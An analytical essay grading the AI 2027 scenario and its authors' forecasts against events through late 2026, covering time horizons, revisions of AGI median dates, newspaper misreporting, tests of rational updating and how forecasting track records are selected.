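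The valuation is well behind the scenario's. Anthropic's November IPO valued it above $1.4 trillion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Investors paid about 17 times annual revenue, compared with about 45 times for the leading company in AI 2027. Because a share price depends on what investors expect later, this gap is slightly better evidence about the scenario's later stages than revenue is. Real investors seem to expect less from the coming years than the fictional ones did, despite seeing much better sales. They could be wrong, and worries about interest rates may also have kept the price down.

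The scenario predicted an 80% time horizon of three work weeks, or about 120 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder set of tasks. A model's 80% horizon must be shorter than its 50% horizon, so even the best public model falls short of the prediction by a factor of at least 4.4, or more than two doublings. METR now estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which puts public models at least seven or eight months behind on this measure. A systematic error of a factor of 2.3, as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered, would not close the gap. An unreleased model might narrow it, since the scenario describes what OpenBrain has internally.

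The forecasters who extended the trend did better here. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, after seeing Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this was much too conservative. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but 27 hours is close to Cotra's January forecast.

The curve was on schedule in early 2026 but far ahead of reality by December because it was superexponential. In February the best 80% horizon was about an hour. To reach 120 hours by the end of the year, the horizon had to double almost seven times in ten months, or about once every six weeks.

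Such a curve looks ordinary at first. Suppose one quantity doubles every four months, while another takes four months to double once and 15% less time for each later doubling. After about seven months, the steady quantity has grown 3.6-fold and the accelerating one fourfold, and nobody could tell them apart with data as noisy as METR's. After 23 months, the steady quantity has grown about 50-fold and the accelerating one about 4,000-fold. Mathematically, the accelerating one becomes infinite before the end of the 27th month. The early grade of 1.04x therefore did very little to confirm the later, steep part of the curve, which distinguished AI 2027 from an ordinary extrapolation.

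### Stretching the timetable

In their February grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65% figure to adjust the dates of the takeoff, which AI 2027 spreads over 2027. They wrote that if everything continued at 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In the story, published in April 2025, the takeoff starts 21 months after publication, in January 2027. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027. The end moves from 33 months after publication to about 51. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

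This is a reasonable way to redate a takeoff if there is going to be one. It can't test whether there will be one, because the calculation produces a date for any pace of progress above zero. If progress had run at 10% of the predicted pace, 21 months would have become 210, and the calculation would have put the start of the takeoff in late 2042. Someone who thinks automated coders would soon run short of computing power or good research ideas could accept the 65% figure without believing any of these dates.

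Kokotajlo's description of the method includes a step at which the scenario could fail. Before adjusting the speed, one checks whether events are "roughly on track" or "veering off in a different direction entirely". In August he concluded that they were on track but a bit slow. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder (AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers) would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. He gave this evidence modest weight, moving his forecast one month earlier. But through 2025 and most of 2026, nearly every account of AI pointed in the same direction. Events would start to diverge from the scenario only once AI was doing much of the research, so passing the check before then proves little.

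The same limit applies to another result that encouraged Kokotajlo. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team estimated the arrival of the Automated Coder in three ways, from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and got similar dates. They admit that they may have subconsciously chosen their inputs to confirm what they already thought. Even exact agreement would not show how long it takes to get from automated coding to superintelligence, because all three methods estimate only when coding will be automated.

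In a box at the end of the scenario's 2026 section, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that the forecast up to that point was "substantially more grounded than what follows". For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI starts to speed up its own development in the scenario, so they projected faster progress than those trends implied, and they warned that these effects are much harder to predict. They allowed one year for AI to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, but thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

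The 2025 grading changes the timeline only slightly compared with that range. At 65% speed, a one-year takeoff would last about 18 months, which is well within what the authors already considered plausible. They also described the project as an "impossible task", comparable to predicting how a third world war would go. Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027 felt more speculative to him than his 2021 scenario had, because the earlier one dealt only with fairly ordinary progress. His success with that scenario, and with the first two years of AI 2027, was in forecasting that kind of progress.

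Early evidence about the harder part is mixed. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, because AI would need judgement to run research by itself. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In the story, Agent-2 has the research taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist by January 2027. But Lifland and colleagues concluded in November that AI was already accelerating progress at Anthropic, five months earlier than in the story. Their estimate is disputed, but it does concern the feedback loop. Either result should change a reader's 30% estimate more than another accurate revenue forecast would.

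### titotal's critique of the timelines model

A scenario's early success would be stronger evidence about its later stages if one well-tested theory had produced both. In 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the code for AI 2027's timelines model, which might seem to be such a theory, and concluded that the model was too weak to rely on.

titotal's objections went beyond the choice of numbers. The structure of the model had little justification, in titotal's view, and there was hardly any data against which to check it. Nothing in the evidence supported superexponential growth in particular, and the formula that the team used for it was arbitrary. The written description of the model also misdescribed parts of the code, and the graph that the team had been sharing didn't show what the model typically produced.

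Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted the point about the graph, withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth and paid titotal $500 under their scheme for rewarding corrections. They also agreed that two parts of the model were inconsistent about how soon AI would master a set of machine learning tasks. But they did not accept the main conclusion and still defended superexponential growth, partly on the intuition that the tasks AI can do get easier to lengthen once they are very long. They would have liked more data on many parts of the model, but they thought that leaving out important factors because nobody had measured them would make the forecast worse.

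They also argued that the conclusion didn't depend on every detail. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, but still gave a 25–40% chance of them by the end of 2027. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but was very confident that growth had no built-in tendency to accelerate would still get more than 10%. The team called its model the "least bad" available and invited others to build a better one.

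That is a fair defence of publishing the model, and 10% is a lot for an event of this size. It is a weaker reason to be impressed by the model's early fit. One reader of the exchange complained that the technical details looked like adjustable settings chosen to match the authors' intuitions, and that informed intuition is a different kind of evidence from an extended trend. Lifland granted that having so many adjustable inputs was a reason for distrust, and that he had probably tuned them somewhat towards his existing beliefs without meaning to. A model with enough adjustable inputs can fit the 2025 data and still predict almost any later date, so the fit is little evidence for the date it predicts.

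Lifland had trusted his own judgement over the model. In 2025 the model's median date for superhuman coders was December 2028, but he moved his overall forecast to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more right. If the team's November forecast of fully automated AI research in 2027 is correct, the model's date was too late and he moved his forecast in the wrong direction.

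## The AI 2027 authors' changes to their own median dates

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo each pushed their median date for AGI back by years, and several newspapers reported that they had backed down. Both moved their dates earlier during 2026, and by November they expected AI to take over AI research in 2027.

The authors give dates for several milestones. The Automated Coder replaces a company's software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher replaces its researchers too, in the sense that the company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, can match or beat the best human specialists at nearly every kind of mental work, and the authors now use "AGI" to mean TED-AI.

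### The dates and the reasons

In January 2026 the two forecasters published a history of their AGI medians in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table starts in early 2025, and its last row applies a change they announced in April 2026, when they moved both medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
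|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gaps that would remain once AI had mastered the benchmarks. He suspected the argument persuaded him because events, particularly the slowdown in gains from pretraining (the long first stage of training a model), had already shaped his intuitions.

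Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose view of the evidence he broadly shared. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have given AI a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up, but much less than it might have. Anyone who had given substantial probability to a jump should have moved their dates later when it didn't happen, even though AI was improving faster than before. By November, Kokotajlo was saying that events were running somewhat slower than AI 2027 and that his median was around 2030.

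In April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, a year after his median for superhuman coders. He added two years in July, after correcting the timelines model and seeing METR's experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. He added two more in November because of early results from a new model of AI progress.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, says that better modelling changed the team's views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's settings, the typical run produced superhuman coders in January 2027 under the old model and in December 2031 under the new one. Two of the five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated. The old model ignored that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and a bug made AI's early contribution too large. Another year came from slower expected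 growth in computing power and staff, and another from counting the computing power that experiments need. The last year came from changes to various estimates, and only about 0.6 of that year was due to AI's measured time horizons growing more slowly than the old settings implied.

Roughly an eighth of the model's shift came from observing AI progress. The rest came from rethinking how AI research works and from fixing mistakes. The later date therefore did not mean that AI had stalled. Forecasters may have good reasons to revise an estimate without any news, as Christiano did when he doubled his after looking up old Olympiad problems.

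The median dates began to move earlier in spring. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported new medians for the Automated Coder, and the team revised them again in August.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
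| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the April change came from a new version of METR's measurements, which showed a faster trend, and from the newest models, which continued it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder, from an 80% time horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

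In their August update, the authors described their timelines as only slightly shorter, although Kokotajlo's median had moved by more than half a year. The update also added coding uplift and revenue to the team's methods.

The November change was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

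### The newspaper error

News stories about a retreat from the earlier dates appeared in January 2026, soon after the new model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described Kokotajlo as rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence in 2034.

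They were right that Kokotajlo expected AGI later than he had in April. But 2027 had been the most likely year, while the new date was a kind of median. In the invented forecast from the first section, the most likely year and the median are three years apart, so a reporter who saw the first one year and the second the next would report a three-year delay even if the forecast had not changed.

The AI Futures Project found this comparison in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. Most of them had also attributed the date on the team's website to Kokotajlo, but the site was using the settings of Lifland, who has consistently expected AGI later than Kokotajlo. The comparison therefore changed forecasters as well as switching from a mode to a median. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if 2028 means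 the middle of that year.

The displayed date wasn't strictly a median either. It came from running the model once with every input set to its median, whereas the median forecast comes from running the model many times with different inputs and taking the middle result. The two can differ a lot. Suppose AGI needs two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or ten years. The median for each stage is two years, so a single run with median inputs gives a total of four years. But the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is eleven years.

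The authors corrected the articles, changed the website to display Kokotajlo's settings and published the full history of their medians. They also conceded that the comparison was "tricky" to get right because they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently.

The title *AI 2027* made it easy to mistake 2027 for a median forecast, especially since Kokotajlo and colleagues introduced the scenario as their "best guess". They discussed their uncertainty in the scenario, but added an explicit note that 2027 was their modal year only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was clearer, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 for most of the time the team spent writing, and changed about two months before the scenario appeared.

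### How a careful forecast should move

A forecaster's probability for a fixed event should not change in a direction the forecaster can predict. If Kokotajlo gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 50% chance today and expects, on average, to give it 60% next month, he has reason to give it 60% now.

A median arrival date can move later just because time passes without the event. If the chance of arrival is a constant 10% each year, the median is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes. At that rate, the medians would have moved nine months later between April 2025 and January 2026. Kokotajlo's moved about 29 months later and Lifland's about 42.

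The passage of time without AGI probably explains even less than nine months of the lengthening, since neither author thought AGI was at all likely in 2025. In the invented forecast, superintelligence had a 4% chance of arriving before 2027. If 2027 begins without it, the median moves only from about April 2030 to about July 2030. Most of the lengthening in 2025 therefore happened because the authors changed their minds.

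Kokotajlo came close to breaking the rule about foreseeable drift. In December 2025 he wrote that he had private information pointing towards shorter timelines and expected his next update to go that way, but he left his median unchanged. This can be consistent, because the rule applies to the average change, not the most likely one. A forecaster might see a 70% chance that a probability will rise by 3 points and a 30% chance that it will fall by 7, which gives an average change of zero. But Kokotajlo also said that he was leaning towards later dates out of caution, and a forecaster who does that on purpose should expect to move his median earlier again. He moved it earlier in April.

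The longer history looks more suspicious at first because Lifland's AGI medians moved earlier with every revision from 2021 to April 2025: 2060, 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Kokotajlo's fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in 2022, although the earliest figures are reconstructions from other forecasts. Someone following Lifland's forecasts in 2024 might have correctly guessed that his next median would be earlier too.

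However, if AGI is coming sooner than most people thought in 2021, good forecasters will mostly revise their dates earlier as they learn this. A long run of revisions in one direction is a fault only if the forecasters could have predicted it from what they knew at the time. Lifland's account suggests that he could have predicted some of his. In 2021 he was discounting short timelines because he thought the people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them, and in 2022 he admitted that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

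The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a more exact test in 2021. It compares how much a probability has moved with how much uncertainty has gone away. If p is the probability of an event, the uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a forecaster who updates correctly, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty:

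expected sum of (new p − old p)² = expected fall in p × (1 − p)

This follows from the rule against foreseeable drift. If the expected value of the new p is the old p, the expected squared change equals the expected rise in p², which equals the expected fall in p × (1 − p). A forecaster who goes from 50% to certainty in one step has a movement of 0.25 and a fall of 0.25. Another who goes from 50% to 70% and back, twice, has a movement of 0.16 and no fall, which suggests that the forecaster is reacting to noise.

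The test requires probabilities for a fixed event, but most of Kokotajlo's published figures from 2025 are medians, which can only be converted roughly. In December 2025 he gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. A lognormal curve with his median, which has a long tail towards later dates, fits both figures fairly well. If his forecast always had this shape, rescaled to match his median at the time, it implies these chances of AGI by the end of 2027.

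| Forecast made | Rough chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | – |
| August 2025 | 29% | 0.023 |
| November 2025 | 24% | 0.003 |
| January 2026 | 20% | 0.002 |
| April 2026 | 29% | 0.008 |

The squared changes add up to about 0.035, and the uncertainty fell by 0.040, from 0.246 to 0.206. These amounts are almost equal, so by this rough estimate the revisions that made headlines were about the right size.

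The November update changes the result. The team's probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. If Kokotajlo, who has usually expected AGI sooner than his colleagues, was at 65%, the update adds 0.13 to the movement and raises the uncertainty nearly to its starting level. Total movement is then about 0.16, and uncertainty has fallen by 0.02 overall. If he was at 50%, total movement is about 0.08 and uncertainty has not fallen.

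One series of forecasts can't show that a forecaster is irrational, because a rational forecaster's current probability has to match their later ones only on average. But the same rule limits how often such a path should occur. Someone at 20% should later reach 65% at most 31% of the time (0.20/0.65), or the average would exceed 20%. Someone at 44% should fall to 20% at most 70% of the time. A rational forecaster should therefore go from 44% down to 20% and then up to 65% in at most about 22% of cases, which is unusual but not nearly rare enough to prove irrationality.

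### Updating, noise or moving the goalposts

The weakest charge is that the authors moved the goalposts, meaning that they changed what counts as success after seeing the results. They have mostly left themselves open to checking. They published old medians that now look bad, along with reasons, and have moved their dates both earlier and later. They did replace their superhuman coder milestone with the somewhat less demanding Automated Coder, so a system that meets the new definition might not meet the old one. But the headline forecast of November 2026 is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build than either. Someone trying to protect a reputation would not choose a stricter milestone with only about a year to go.

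The changes are also decent evidence of sound updating. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect AGI sooner if benchmark trends continued at their current pace or AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. He thought the benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow. They continued, Anthropic's quarterly sales grew about twelvefold in a year, and he moved his dates earlier, as he had said he would.

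These dates are still imprecise. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the team's August methods, the simplest of which uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

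Other defensible inputs produce very different dates. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey, and their answers imply a doubling time of about three and a half months, after correcting for one unusually strong model. Those figures put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible speed-up, based on an experiment by METR. That starting value and his own doubling time put the Automated Coder in the spring of 2030. The two dates are nearly three years apart, and every input comes from the team's own discussion.

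The choice of curve matters as much. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that replacing accelerating growth in time horizons with steady exponential growth pushed his date for the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034. With the shorter doubling time of recent models, steady growth put the date at 2030. The data available at the time were not enough to show which curve was right.

In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. With a range this wide, changing one assumption can easily move the median by two years. Headlines still gave only the median.

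The model also made a poor forecast for November. The authors infer from METR's report that AI itself had sped up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If a rival model had put it at 20%, the evidence would favour the rival by at least 5 to 1. The inference may be wrong, because METR would not have been surprised if total progress was only 1.3 times as fast as the historical rate. But if the authors trust the inference enough to bring their dates forward, they should also trust the model less.

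The AI 2027 authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But one of their main methods was to keep the model and discard every run that didn't match the new estimate. The remaining runs had a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and that date moved later when they also required the runs to match a second estimate, for May 2026. Discarding runs is the right procedure if the model is sound and only its settings were uncertain. If the model is missing something, the few remaining runs may match the present for the wrong reasons, and their forecasts for 2027 deserve little trust.

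Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the November change but not its size, and put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also complained that many people were making up for an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. If that is true of the AI 2027 authors, part of the jump should have come in smaller steps before November. The rough test above would then have given a better result, because several small changes add up to less squared movement than one large change of the same total size.

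The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with them within weeks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Tadepalli also objects that faster AI research is evidence about when AI will automate AI research, not about how soon such an AI will master everything else. People with long timelines often think mastering everything else requires real-world data, which is slow to collect. The objection counts more against the 35–65% for TED-AI than against the date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

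The revisions look like honest updating by people whose method can't support a narrow date. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by two and a half years in nine months, then by a year and a half in the other direction within three months. A reader should treat any median from this group as uncertain by at least two or three years. The revisions only slightly reduce the group's credibility on the claim that AGI could come soon, which they held throughout, but reduce it more on any particular year.

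### If nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown" by governments or AI companies.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the earlier supporting documents implied an allowance for such slowdowns, although the forecasters had not thought much about it and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. Since August they have forecast how AI would develop if it progressed as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the older medians harder to compare with the newer ones. A forecast that allows for government intervention gives a later date for AGI than a forecast of when companies could build it, and a reader of the 2025 figures cannot always tell which date the author meant.

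The condition became a practical problem at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. If no Superhuman AI Researcher has appeared by the end of 2027, the authors could cite these measures to argue that their condition had failed.

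To their credit, they made that excuse hard to use by estimating each measure's effect within a day of the announcement, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The team's modelling gave a median delay of only two or three days from the pause in pretraining, because other research continues, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about two weeks later and TED-AI about four weeks later. Even a wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement, which Anthropic's chief executive has proposed as an industry rule, would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by only about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months.

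The mathematician Olle Häggström was even less impressed. He had earlier compared Anthropic's plans to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he thought 85 was closer. By any of these estimates, the measures so far are not a substantial slowdown. The 14-day wait might explain the miss if the milestone arrives in January 2028, but not if it arrives in 2029.

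A real slowdown would be much harder to deal with, because companies and governments are most likely to slow AI down when it is advancing fastest. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher is technically possible in 2027. If it is, there is a 50% chance that somebody deliberately slows development enough to prevent it that year. If it isn't, there is only a 10% chance of a slowdown. The chance that nobody slows down is then 66%, made up of a 30% chance that the milestone arrives and a 36% chance that it doesn't. The forecast therefore comes true in only about 45% of the cases without a slowdown, even though 60% was the right estimate of technical feasibility.

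Excluding every case with a slowdown is therefore too harsh on the authors, and counting those cases as misses is harsher still. But accepting any slowdown as an excuse would make the forecast impossible to falsify. The fairest approach is to estimate the delay from each slowdown measure when someone announces it, as Lifland did, and move the deadline by that amount before anyone knows the result.

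## How track records are selected and graded

Somebody has usually chosen what goes into a forecaster's record before readers see it. Forecasters mention their successes more often than their failures, and critics do the reverse. A bold guess that comes true can make someone famous, while most people whose bold guesses failed stay unknown.

Suppose 100 forecasters answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about three of them will. Journalists may then interview those three and never hear of the other 97.

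A perfect score is evidence of skill, even though some forecasters get one by luck. If 100 forecasters each answer five yes-or-no questions, ten might have real skill and get each question right 80% of the time, while the other 90 guess and are right half the time. On average, about 3.3 skilled forecasters and 2.8 guessers will get perfect scores. A forecaster with a perfect score then has a 54% chance of being skilled, up from 10%.

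A group's best score is almost no evidence about the group's skill. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff point to a member of their group who got all five forecasts right. If the group has 100 people and they all chose their answers by tossing coins, there is a 96% chance that at least one would have a perfect score. The likelihood ratio in favour of the group having any skill is therefore at most 1/0.96, or 1.04.

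Choosing among one person's predictions causes even more trouble. If someone makes 20 predictions by tossing a coin, there is a 99% chance that at least five will be right and the same chance that at least five will be wrong. An admirer can then accurately list five hits, and a critic five misses. A reader who sees only one list needs to know how many predictions it came from.

### What should count as a record

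Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, accused Yudkowsky of taking credit for forecasts he had never properly made. Yudkowsky had been mocking users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for moving their predicted dates for AGI earlier only after an obvious "whack on the head". Jotto999, a Metaculus forecaster, compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, adds that nobody can predict when, and claims to have been right whenever the market falls.

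Jotto999 set four conditions for giving a forecasting record credit. The forecaster must register each forecast in advance, so that nobody can drop or reword it. The wording must be clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened. Each forecast needs a probability, so that others can check whether things the forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. And there must be enough forecasts to rule out luck or selective reporting.

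Yudkowsky didn't meet these conditions. He acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median date for AGI well before 2050, but he avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the probabilities would be "stupider". Jotto999 replied that practice would improve them, and credited Yudkowsky for his bets with Christiano and the economist Bryan Caplan.

Kokotajlo commented on the post that he thought his AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast. But he did not claim a better track record, because he hardly had one and most of the AGI questions were years from resolving. He considered it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him.

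Other critics thought the conditions excluded most of what people know about a thinker. The chemist Linus Pauling did Nobel-winning work and later made bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. Both are evidence about his judgement, though neither included a list of probabilities. Defenders of scored forecasting pointed to Elon Musk, who has built very successful companies and is notorious for missing his own deadlines.

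The four conditions are sensible for deciding whether someone's probabilities are accurate, but they are too strict as a rule for what counts as evidence at all. A vague success can have a likelihood ratio above 1, though not far above, because people who held other views could often have claimed the same success. For example, Yudkowsky had said "well before 2050", and the Metaculus forecast later moved from 2052 to 2035. Without a full distribution from Yudkowsky, his colleague Rob Bensinger made only a small adjustment in Yudkowsky's favour. That success was also only a change in other people's forecasts, which could be wrong.

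Yudkowsky also claimed that he had done better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about takeoff. He clearly had on some points. Hanson had predicted that AI would learn to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing, and large language models did the opposite. Christiano agreed, in the comments on Jotto999's post, that Yudkowsky had been right to expect more from AI and from general methods. But the debate was about whether a small group could suddenly take over the world with AI, and Christiano thought this looked even less likely than it had in 2008, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars.

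One commenter disagreed and expected teams of about ten people to keep pushing AI forward. Ten months later, another commenter counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, and the first conceded that this was evidence against small teams. Whether Yudkowsky or his opponent comes out ahead therefore depends on which claims a reader counts. The claim about small groups is among Yudkowsky's weakest, and it matters more than the claim about CYC for judging how fast takeoff will be.

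Formal scoring leaves some of these choices open. The forecaster Jotto999 had forecasts on 1,114 Metaculus questions and had never updated most of them. Jotto999 averaged fewer points per question than the Metaculus community, but usually did slightly better than the community's median on numerical questions where Jotto999 made a single forecast shortly before the question closed. A forecaster's total points also tend to rise with time spent on the site. Jotto999 suggested comparing each forecast with the community's forecast on the same question at the same moment, which removes most of the advantage of answering late or often.

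### A list of Yudkowsky's mistakes

Also in 2022, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people were deferring too much to Yudkowsky, who had just written that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's risk estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other clever person who had spent a reasonable time on the subject. To support this, he listed some of Yudkowsky's past predictions that seemed dramatic and overconfident.

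Two of the predictions Garfinkel listed had clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Soon afterwards, he and his colleagues guessed that their own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also included Yudkowsky's confidence that AI progress would be sudden, be confined to one project and need little computing power, and his treatment of the early arguments for AI risk as close to conclusive.

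Critics objected that Garfinkel had chosen the examples to make Yudkowsky look bad. One said it would be easy to write a more damaging list about any leading figure in effective altruism, the movement in which the argument took place. The same critic compared the oldest examples to school essays. Yudkowsky had long since disowned everything he wrote before 2002.

Garfinkel had already called the examples cherry-picked. He later explained that he had read many old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that Yudkowsky's record was worse than its reputation, and used the cases that came to mind first. He had planned to present them as the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but dropped this claim because he couldn't show that the sample was fair. He also accepted that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or left it out.

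However, he defended using old forecasts because predictions about distant technology take decades to fail, so the clearest failures will always be old. The nanotechnology forecast was also a serious one, since Yudkowsky had devoted years of work to the danger, and it closely resembled his later forecast about AI.

How much the list should count depends on what the same search would find in other people's writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic could find mistakes this bad in the early work of 90% of overconfident thinkers. If the critic could also find them in the early work of 60% of well-calibrated thinkers, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5 in favour of overconfidence, but if that figure is 10%, the ratio is 9. Garfinkel and his critics disagreed mostly about how common such mistakes are among well-calibrated thinkers, and neither side had searched anyone else's old writing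 to check.

A forecaster's record also has to be compared with the records of people who made similarly ambitious claims. Simply counting mistakes favors people who never say anything new about the future, since they will have no embarrassing predictions. One critic argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that Yudkowsky had been right to take AI risk seriously long before most people did. Garfinkel replied that this is a reason to consider Yudkowsky's ideas, but not to adopt his probabilities. By 2022 the people in this debate already took the risk seriously and needed to know whether it was closer to 5% or 99%.

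The unsettled examples on the list should carry almost no weight. For example, whether AI will make a sudden jump is part of the dispute over takeoff. A reader who counts Yudkowsky's prediction of a jump as a mistake, and then uses that mistake to dismiss his view of takeoff, has assumed the answer to a question still in dispute.

### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* is the best-known forecasting record used to argue for trusting long-range AI claims. He and his colleagues cited it in support of AI 2027. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the story's chapters on 2022 to 2024.

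| Chapter | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already well known, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. Every failed prediction was rated at least 3. One of the most impressive successes was the 2023 prediction that AI revenue would pay back training costs within about a year. The worst failures included a prediction that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because companies had built many new factories.

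Still, the grades were rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. Deciding what counted as a prediction also took judgement. An OpenAI model, o3-mini, given the same text, found two predictions that the grader had missed, one of which contained the word "predict". When the model graded predictions itself, without web access, its scores differed from the human grader's by an average of 0.75 on a 0-to-2 scale.

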